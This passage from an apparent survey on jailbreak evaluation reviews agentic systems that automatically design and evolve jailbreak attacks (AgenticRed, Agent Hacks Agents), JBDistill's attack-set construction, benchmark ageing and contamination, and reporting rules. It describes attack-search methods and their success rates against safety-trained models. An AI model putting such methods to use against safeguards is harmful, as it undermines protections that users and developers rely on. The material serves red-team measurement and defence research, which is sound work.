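Gautam and colleagues tested how much freedom the agent needs. Against GPT-4.1, an agent that could change only numerical settings averaged a 46% success rate in the later rounds. One that could also add templates averaged 64%, and one that could rewrite any part of the program averaged 79%, though the best single rounds of these two agents were close, at 83% and 85%. All three agents started with the same nine techniques, so the test measures the value of being able to rework known attacks, not the value of the collection.

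### AgenticRed: redesigning the whole system

Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRED*, had GPT-5 redesign the entire red-team system, including how it generates prompts, uses feedback and decides when to stop. The search starts from two existing designs. In each generation GPT-5 writes several new systems, the researchers' code tries them on a few harmful requests, and the best one joins the archive. These are the success rates on HarmBench, in percent:

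| Target | AutoDAN-Turbo | Adversarial Reasoning | AgenticRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36 | 60 | 96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 88 | 98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83 | 80 | 100 |

The published method Adversarial Reasoning inspired the stronger of the two starting designs. The same judge that guided the search also measured these seemingly large gains. With StrongREJECT as the judge instead, AgenticRed averaged 0.58 out of 1 on Llama 2 and 0.59 on Llama 3, still far above AutoDAN-Turbo's 0.12 and 0.23.

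The systems also worked on models not used in their design, with success rates of 100% on GPT-5.1 and 88% on GPT-5.2. X-Teaming, the best older method in the comparison, reached 95.5% and 75.5%, but it did better than the new systems on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 67.9% compared with 60%. The older methods' figures come from another paper, so differences of a few points may be due to different test conditions.

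Yuan and colleagues argue that GPT-5 went beyond recombining the two designs in the archive. That seems right, but they trace several of its additions to published jailbreak research it had learned in training. The systems also repeated the same ideas. Over ten generations against Llama 2, all ten systems used attack templates and eight used the same approach to suppressing refusals. The researchers blame the training data for this.

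The starting archive mattered too. When they removed the stronger of the two designs, the search stopped improving after the second generation.

### What replay alone achieves

An agent that starts from published attacks should at least beat those attacks run unchanged. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison. The attacks targeted agents such as Claude Code, which can edit files and run commands, so an attack succeeded if it caused a harmful action rather than a harmful answer. The paper's system stores explanations of why an attack works, along with evidence that would disprove each explanation. The paper compared this system with five other methods, including an adapted AutoRISE, and with the attacks published alongside each benchmark. Every method got one attempt per test case.

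| Benchmark | Published attacks, unchanged | Adapted AutoRISE | Mao and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 60.0 | 54.1 | 76.1 |
| AgentDyn | 8.0 | 6.3 | 22.6 |
| DTap | 42.9 | 38.1 | 42.2 |
| Mean | 37.0 | 32.8 | 47.0 |

(These are average success rates, in percent, over two agent programs and three models.)

Mao and colleagues report that the new system beat its strongest rival, the adapted AutoRISE, by 14.2 points. But replaying the published attacks unchanged scored higher on average than each of the five rivals, and the new system beat replay by only 10 points. On DTap, replay did slightly better than the new system.

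The control is demanding because the published attacks belong to the same benchmarks as the test cases, while the other methods had to write new attacks without feedback. The adapted AutoRISE also lost its main strength, because it could not keep editing its program during the test. Still, without the replay figures, a reader would assume that the search had improved on the published attacks.

### Separating retrieval, recombination and invention

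A high success rate cannot show where an attack came from. To separate the possible sources, a tester could give the same agent different libraries and hold everything else constant, including the compute budget, the targets and the judge. The agent would have no internet access, and "recent" entries would be ones published after its training data ends. Otherwise it might already know them. Here is how the results might look, with invented numbers:

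| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Old entries with automatic tuning, no agent | 40% |
| Agent with the library removed | 35% |
| Agent with old entries only | 55% |
| Agent with old entries and ten more old ones | 57% |
| Agent with old entries and ten recent ones | 65% |

In this example, the old library raises the agent's rate by 20 points (55% versus 35%). The agent's reworking of the old entries adds 15 points beyond what tuning achieves (55% versus 40%). Adding ten recent entries raises the rate by another 10 points. Adding ten more old entries instead raises it by 2, so 8 of the 10 points come from recency. Those 8 points should matter most to a company deciding whether to pay for continuous searches.

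Each version would need several runs, because one lucky discovery can change the rest of an agent's search. For example, the two Claude runs against the safeguard ended with quite different algorithms.

Success rates still don't show how much of the 15 points comes from recombination and how much from invention. To separate the two, people who did not build the system would have to compare each successful attack with everything published before the run. They could also remove borrowed components one at a time and see whether the attack still works. If it fails without one, that component is essential, though the agent may still have used it in a new way.

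Whether an attack counts as new will depend on how finely the reviewers describe it. On the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that most jailbreaks share a common set of skills, and that skills from earlier attacks can largely account for unseen ones. By contrast, *RedDarwin* (2026), which describes another system that evolves attacks, lists 364 mechanisms in 65 attack programs, and 340 of them appear only once. Nearly every attack will count as old if the reviewers describe it as broadly as "uses an encoding", and as new if they add enough detail, so they should settle the level of detail before they see the results.

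None of these papers ran the full test. *Claudini* came closest by cutting the library to one method, but it left internet access on and did not split the library by date. Yuan and colleagues removed one of two starting designs, and Gautam and colleagues varied only what the agent could edit. AutoRedTeamer ran a test without the attacks its agent had added, but did not separate old papers from recent ones.

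*Claudini*'s library would suit the missing comparison well, since 24 of its 33 methods date from 2024 or earlier and nine from 2025 or 2026. According to the published histories, Claude's best random-text method and its 80% method for the safeguard both build on attacks from 2024, and only the 75% method uses a component from 2026. A library that stopped at the end of 2024 might therefore have done nearly as well, but testing this would require a rerun without the newer methods.

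## JBDistill and other ways to keep an attack set current

A set of attacks becomes less useful after it is published, because developers can train their models against it. JBDistill is a program that replaces such a set with little effort. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes how it turns published attack methods into a fixed list of prompts, and how a tester can run it again when the list becomes less effective. Testers give every model the same prompts, so the results are easier to compare than those from an attacker that writes new text for each model.

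### How JBDistill builds a set

1. It starts with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. It runs published attacks on each request against four small open models, called development models. The single-message version uses TAP, PAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and Adversarial Reasoning. Another version uses four attacks that take several turns. All the resulting prompts go into a pool.
3. It tries the prompts on the development models and counts how many models each one breaks, from zero to four.
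4. It keeps 500 prompts. The simplest rule takes those that broke the most models. A more balanced rule goes through the requests in turn and picks, for each one, the prompt that breaks the most models not yet broken on that request.
5. To renew the set, the tester reruns these steps with new random choices, or adds newer models and attacks.

Zhang and colleagues tested the single-message sets on ten models that had played no part in the selection:

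| Set of prompts | Average success rate | Pairs of models it could tell apart | Requests included |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests, no jailbreak | 18.4% | 75.6% | 100% |
| DAN-style templates | 27.4% | 75.6% | 97.5% |
| PAP alone | 69.9% | 77.8% | 98.5% |
| JBDistill, random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| JBDistill, most models broken | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| JBDistill, balanced rule | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |

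(A set can tell two models apart if the 95% confidence intervals of their success rates do not overlap.)

Selection raised the success rate 29 points above that of a random choice. But nearly all the models then failed most of the time, which made the set worse at comparing them, and selection also dropped more than a fifth of the requests. The balanced rule is better for a benchmark, even though its success rate is lower.

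The attack set that averaged 81.8% success in the main test also succeeded more than 60% of the time on each of 13 models in a wider test, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1. But the wider test left out Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, the only model in the main test that resisted the attacks well. The attacks worked on it only 7% of the time, so the other nine models in the main test must have averaged about 90%. Nasr and colleagues later broke Circuit Breakers on every HarmBench request with an adaptive attack, so the model's measured robustness of 93% holds only for prompts written against other models.

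The set also became outdated quickly. In AutoRISE's 2026 tests, its attacks seldom worked on Grok 4 and almost never worked on GPT-5.2. Those tests used different judges, so the results can't be used to calculate how fast the set lost effectiveness. But attacks that almost never succeed can't distinguish one strong model from another.

### Do new prompts from old methods count as fresh?

Zhang and colleagues built a second set that shared no prompts with the first and compared how the two ranked the ten models. Ten models make 45 pairs. If *d* pairs change order, the agreement between the rankings is

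τ = 1 − 2*d* / 45

The researchers report a τ of 0.822, which means four pairs of models changed order between the two sets. That is good agreement for a benchmark that replaces all its prompts. But both sets came from the same methods, and no developer had trained on the first before the researchers tried the second. The comparison also covers only the ranking, so we can't tell whether the second set was harder.

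Whether the new prompts are fresh depends on what the model learned from the developer's training. New wording will expose the weakness if the model learned to refuse particular texts. If it learned to recognize the typical style of PAP or TAP prompts, it will also recognize new prompts from the same method, and the score will overstate how well it resists other methods. Peng and colleagues' filters did better on the familiar form of an attack than on its variants, which suggests that both things happen.

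Using a different model to write the attacks may refresh a set more than rerunning the same model with different random choices. JBDistill used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, to write at least some of the prompts for each of its four single-message attacks. The PAP method is almost as old as Mixtral, but it still worked on Fable 5.1 when Franco used a 2026 model to write the text. A regenerated prompt should therefore have two dates, one for its text and one for its method.

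### BenchRisk and the short life of public tests

Most public benchmarks have few protections against ageing. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 benchmarks for a project called BenchRisk. They listed 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 safeguards. For each problem,

risk = severity × likelihood

Each problem's likelihood starts at 1, and a benchmark earns credit for every safeguard that reduces the risk. For example, developers can tune a model to a test if they can run it as often as they like. The reviewers gave this problem a severity of 0.8. They judged that AILuminate's restriction on such runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56. WinoGrande, a public reasoning test, has no such restriction and earns no credit for this problem.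 BenchRisk adds up the credits and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

On longevity, AILuminate scored 75 and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scored 52. Both have private test items. No other benchmark scored above 28. Half scored 5 or less, and six scored zero. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mostly to academic researchers publishing their data so that others can repeat the work.

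These scores measure precautions, not how long a benchmark stayed useful. They depend on expert judgment. When five reviewers separately scored the same benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 safeguards. Some reviewers had also worked on AILuminate, and the list of problems began with MLCommons' own benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this probably favors those benchmarks. They could compare scores with actual progress for only seven benchmarks, too few to draw a conclusion. None of the 26 benchmarks is a collection of jailbreak attacks as such.

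Keeping an attack set secret may slow its ageing but not stop it. ARC-AGI's creators suspect that competitors overfitted to the benchmark's private puzzles without seeing them, through about 10,000 scored attempts over four years. Developers who receive enough scores could likewise overfit to the attacks that Maple and colleagues withhold.

Even new benchmarks can stop separating the top models well. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 no longer did so, including 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old.

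### How public attacks get into training data

Some researchers openly train models on public attack sets. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains on 100 HarmBench requests paired with public PAIR jailbreaks and tests on 100 other requests in the same format. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* builds between 830 and 1,330 training examples from HarmBench and measures attack success on two other collections. Neither paper reuses its training requests as a test, but a problem arises when someone else runs HarmBench on the trained model and treats the improvement as general.

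Attack sets can also get into training data by accident, when a developer collects web pages that include repositories and paper appendices. Testing is another possible way in, because running an attack on a hosted model sends the prompt to its operator. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that monitors live traffic for new jailbreaks and updates itself when it confirms one. Over six rounds, its developers identified three jailbreak techniques and three neglected kinds of harm, and they released test sets for all six, which other developers can now train on.

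After a model is trained on an attack set, a better score on the same set may partly reflect memorization. The model may have learned the particular requests, the wording around them or patterns typical of an attack method. Testing with new requests can detect only whether it memorized the original requests.

*SoK* includes such a test, in which the researchers ran 13 attacks with HarmBench requests and again with new requests chosen to be unlike them. The attacks' success rate was lower on o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on two older models, by 40.2 points with the HarmBench requests and 36.0 points with the new ones. Memorized requests therefore explain little of this gap. But the newer models' familiarity with the attacks could still explain much of it, because both figures come from the same 13 attacks.

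The researchers also trained the two older models on HarmBench directly. They report that attack success then fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and 26.1 on the new requests, which would mean that nearly all the benefit carried over to the new requests. One of those figures is probably wrong, because the results for Mistral 7B on HarmBench and for Qwen 2.5 7B on the new requests are identical for all 13 attacks, which looks like a copying error. The researchers also treat Qwen 2.5 7B as older than HarmBench, although it came out about seven months later and its developers could have used the set.

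A large gap between public and new prompts does not prove memorization either. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of public prompts and 33.8% of newly written ones. The new prompts were also subtler, with harmful aims hidden in business or research settings. One published example asks what protects against social engineering, a question many people would consider harmless. Young acknowledges that the drop could come from the change in style. A cleaner test would use the same methods, attacking model and kinds of request for both sets, so that they differed only in whether the developer could have seen the prompts.

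### Security tests as a price index

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that security benchmarks should work like a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a basket of goods that statisticians update as buying habits change. They want a representative set of tasks that changes as new weaknesses appear and developers patch old ones. Their paper is about AI agents that do security work, such as finding flaws in software, so the argument applies to jailbreaks only by analogy.

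Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with BrokenBench, a fictional benchmark released in 2024. In their scenario, developers have fixed most of the flaws in it by 2026 and published explanations, so a newly trained agent can score well by remembering them. Because the scenario is invented, it isn't evidence of how fast benchmarks age. They also give the real example of intrusion-detection datasets from the 1990s, which researchers kept using for over a decade although the data were obsolete within two years.

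The analogy is weak for jailbreaks in two ways. Statisticians can survey what households buy, but nobody has a comparable survey of what attackers use, and the votes on JailbreakChat were only a rough substitute. An index is also an average, so an index of attacks would need to be reported with an any-success rate.

When statisticians change the basket of goods in a price index, they price the old and new baskets over the same period so that they don't mistake a change of goods for a change in prices. Testers can do the same by running old and new attacks on the same models.

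### A stable core and a dated new portion

Testers can use a fixed attack set to compare this year's model with last year's, but the attacks become less relevant over time. Updating the set keeps it relevant, but a different score may then come from the model or from the new attacks. *MobileJailBench* (2026), a test for mobile agents, adapts its attacks within each release and adds tasks between releases. Comparing scores from two such releases is of little use unless some models are tested on both.

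For *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade and colleagues (2026) rewrote the prompts of AIR-Bench, a 2024 set of harmful requests, and ran the English prompts from both versions on 14 models with the same judge. On a scale where 1 means a model refused everything, scores on the new prompts were 0.06 lower on average. Kimi K2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.62, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.61 to 0.64, so adding 0.06 to every new score would not make the two versions comparable. Two models scored 1.00 on both versions because a filter in front of them had blocked every new prompt, so their scores can't be used to judge which version is harder.

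Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a stable set with a live one. For jailbreaks, that might work as in this example, which uses invented success rates. The stable core contains attacks published before January. The live set has a spring portion, with attacks from April to June, and an autumn portion, with attacks from October and November.

| Target | Core | Spring portion | Autumn portion |
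|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, released in March | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Model B, released in September | 8% | 12% | 40% |

A tester who used only the core would report 92% robustness for Model B and miss that recent attacks succeed 40% of the time. A tester who used a new set each season, with no overlap, would record attack success rates of 30% for Model A in spring and 40% for Model B in autumn, and wrongly conclude that the newer model was weaker. When Model A is also run on the autumn attacks, their success rate is 45%, up from 30% in spring, although the model hasn't changed, so the autumn attacks are harder to resist.

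Model B leads by 12 points on the core and 18 on the spring portion, but by only 5 on the autumn portion. Its developer could have trained on everything except the autumn attacks, so the improvement may be largely limited to attacks used in its training. With 100 attempts per cell, though, a 5-point lead could easily be due to chance.

This design depends on Model A remaining available and unchanged. Developers retire hosted models, so at least one of the linking models should have downloadable weights. Testers should also save the answers so they can rescore them all if they change the judge.

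### Reporting rules

The first rule is to date each attack and each target version. An attack's date should be its first public appearance, not the day a tool collected it. Jailbreaks can take so long to reach a prompt-sharing site that one published before a model's release appears to be newer than the model. For a target, the report should give the exact version, its release date, the test date and any filters in front of it.

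With those dates, a tester can report separate results for attacks published before and after the model's release. JBDistill's average for GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, mixes two methods from before the release (TAP and PAP) with two from after it (AutoDAN-Turbo and Adversarial Reasoning). The release date is only a rough guide to what the developer could have known, because training on the attacks may have ended months earlier. An operator can also update a hosted system's filters at any time, so the date of the last known update is a better dividing line for those systems. An attack that only rewords an older method belongs in the same group as that method.

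Known and adaptive attacks need separate scores because, in a pooled score, a large number of blocked templates can hide an adaptive attacker's successes, as happened in Franco's results. The adaptive score should come with the number of attempts and the name of the attacking model. JBDistill's TAP prompts count as fixed attacks here because the search that produced them adapted to a development model, without using the target's replies.

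Finally, the tester should confirm that each retrieved attack still works on a reference model other than the target. One success in several tries is enough if a person checks the answer. A higher threshold, such as AutoRedTeamer's 30%, would discard weak attacks that might work in combination. Using more than one reference model helps, because a small model may fail to decode a cipher that a larger one can. If an attack fails on all of them, the tester should list it as unconfirmed and leave it out of the robustness score.
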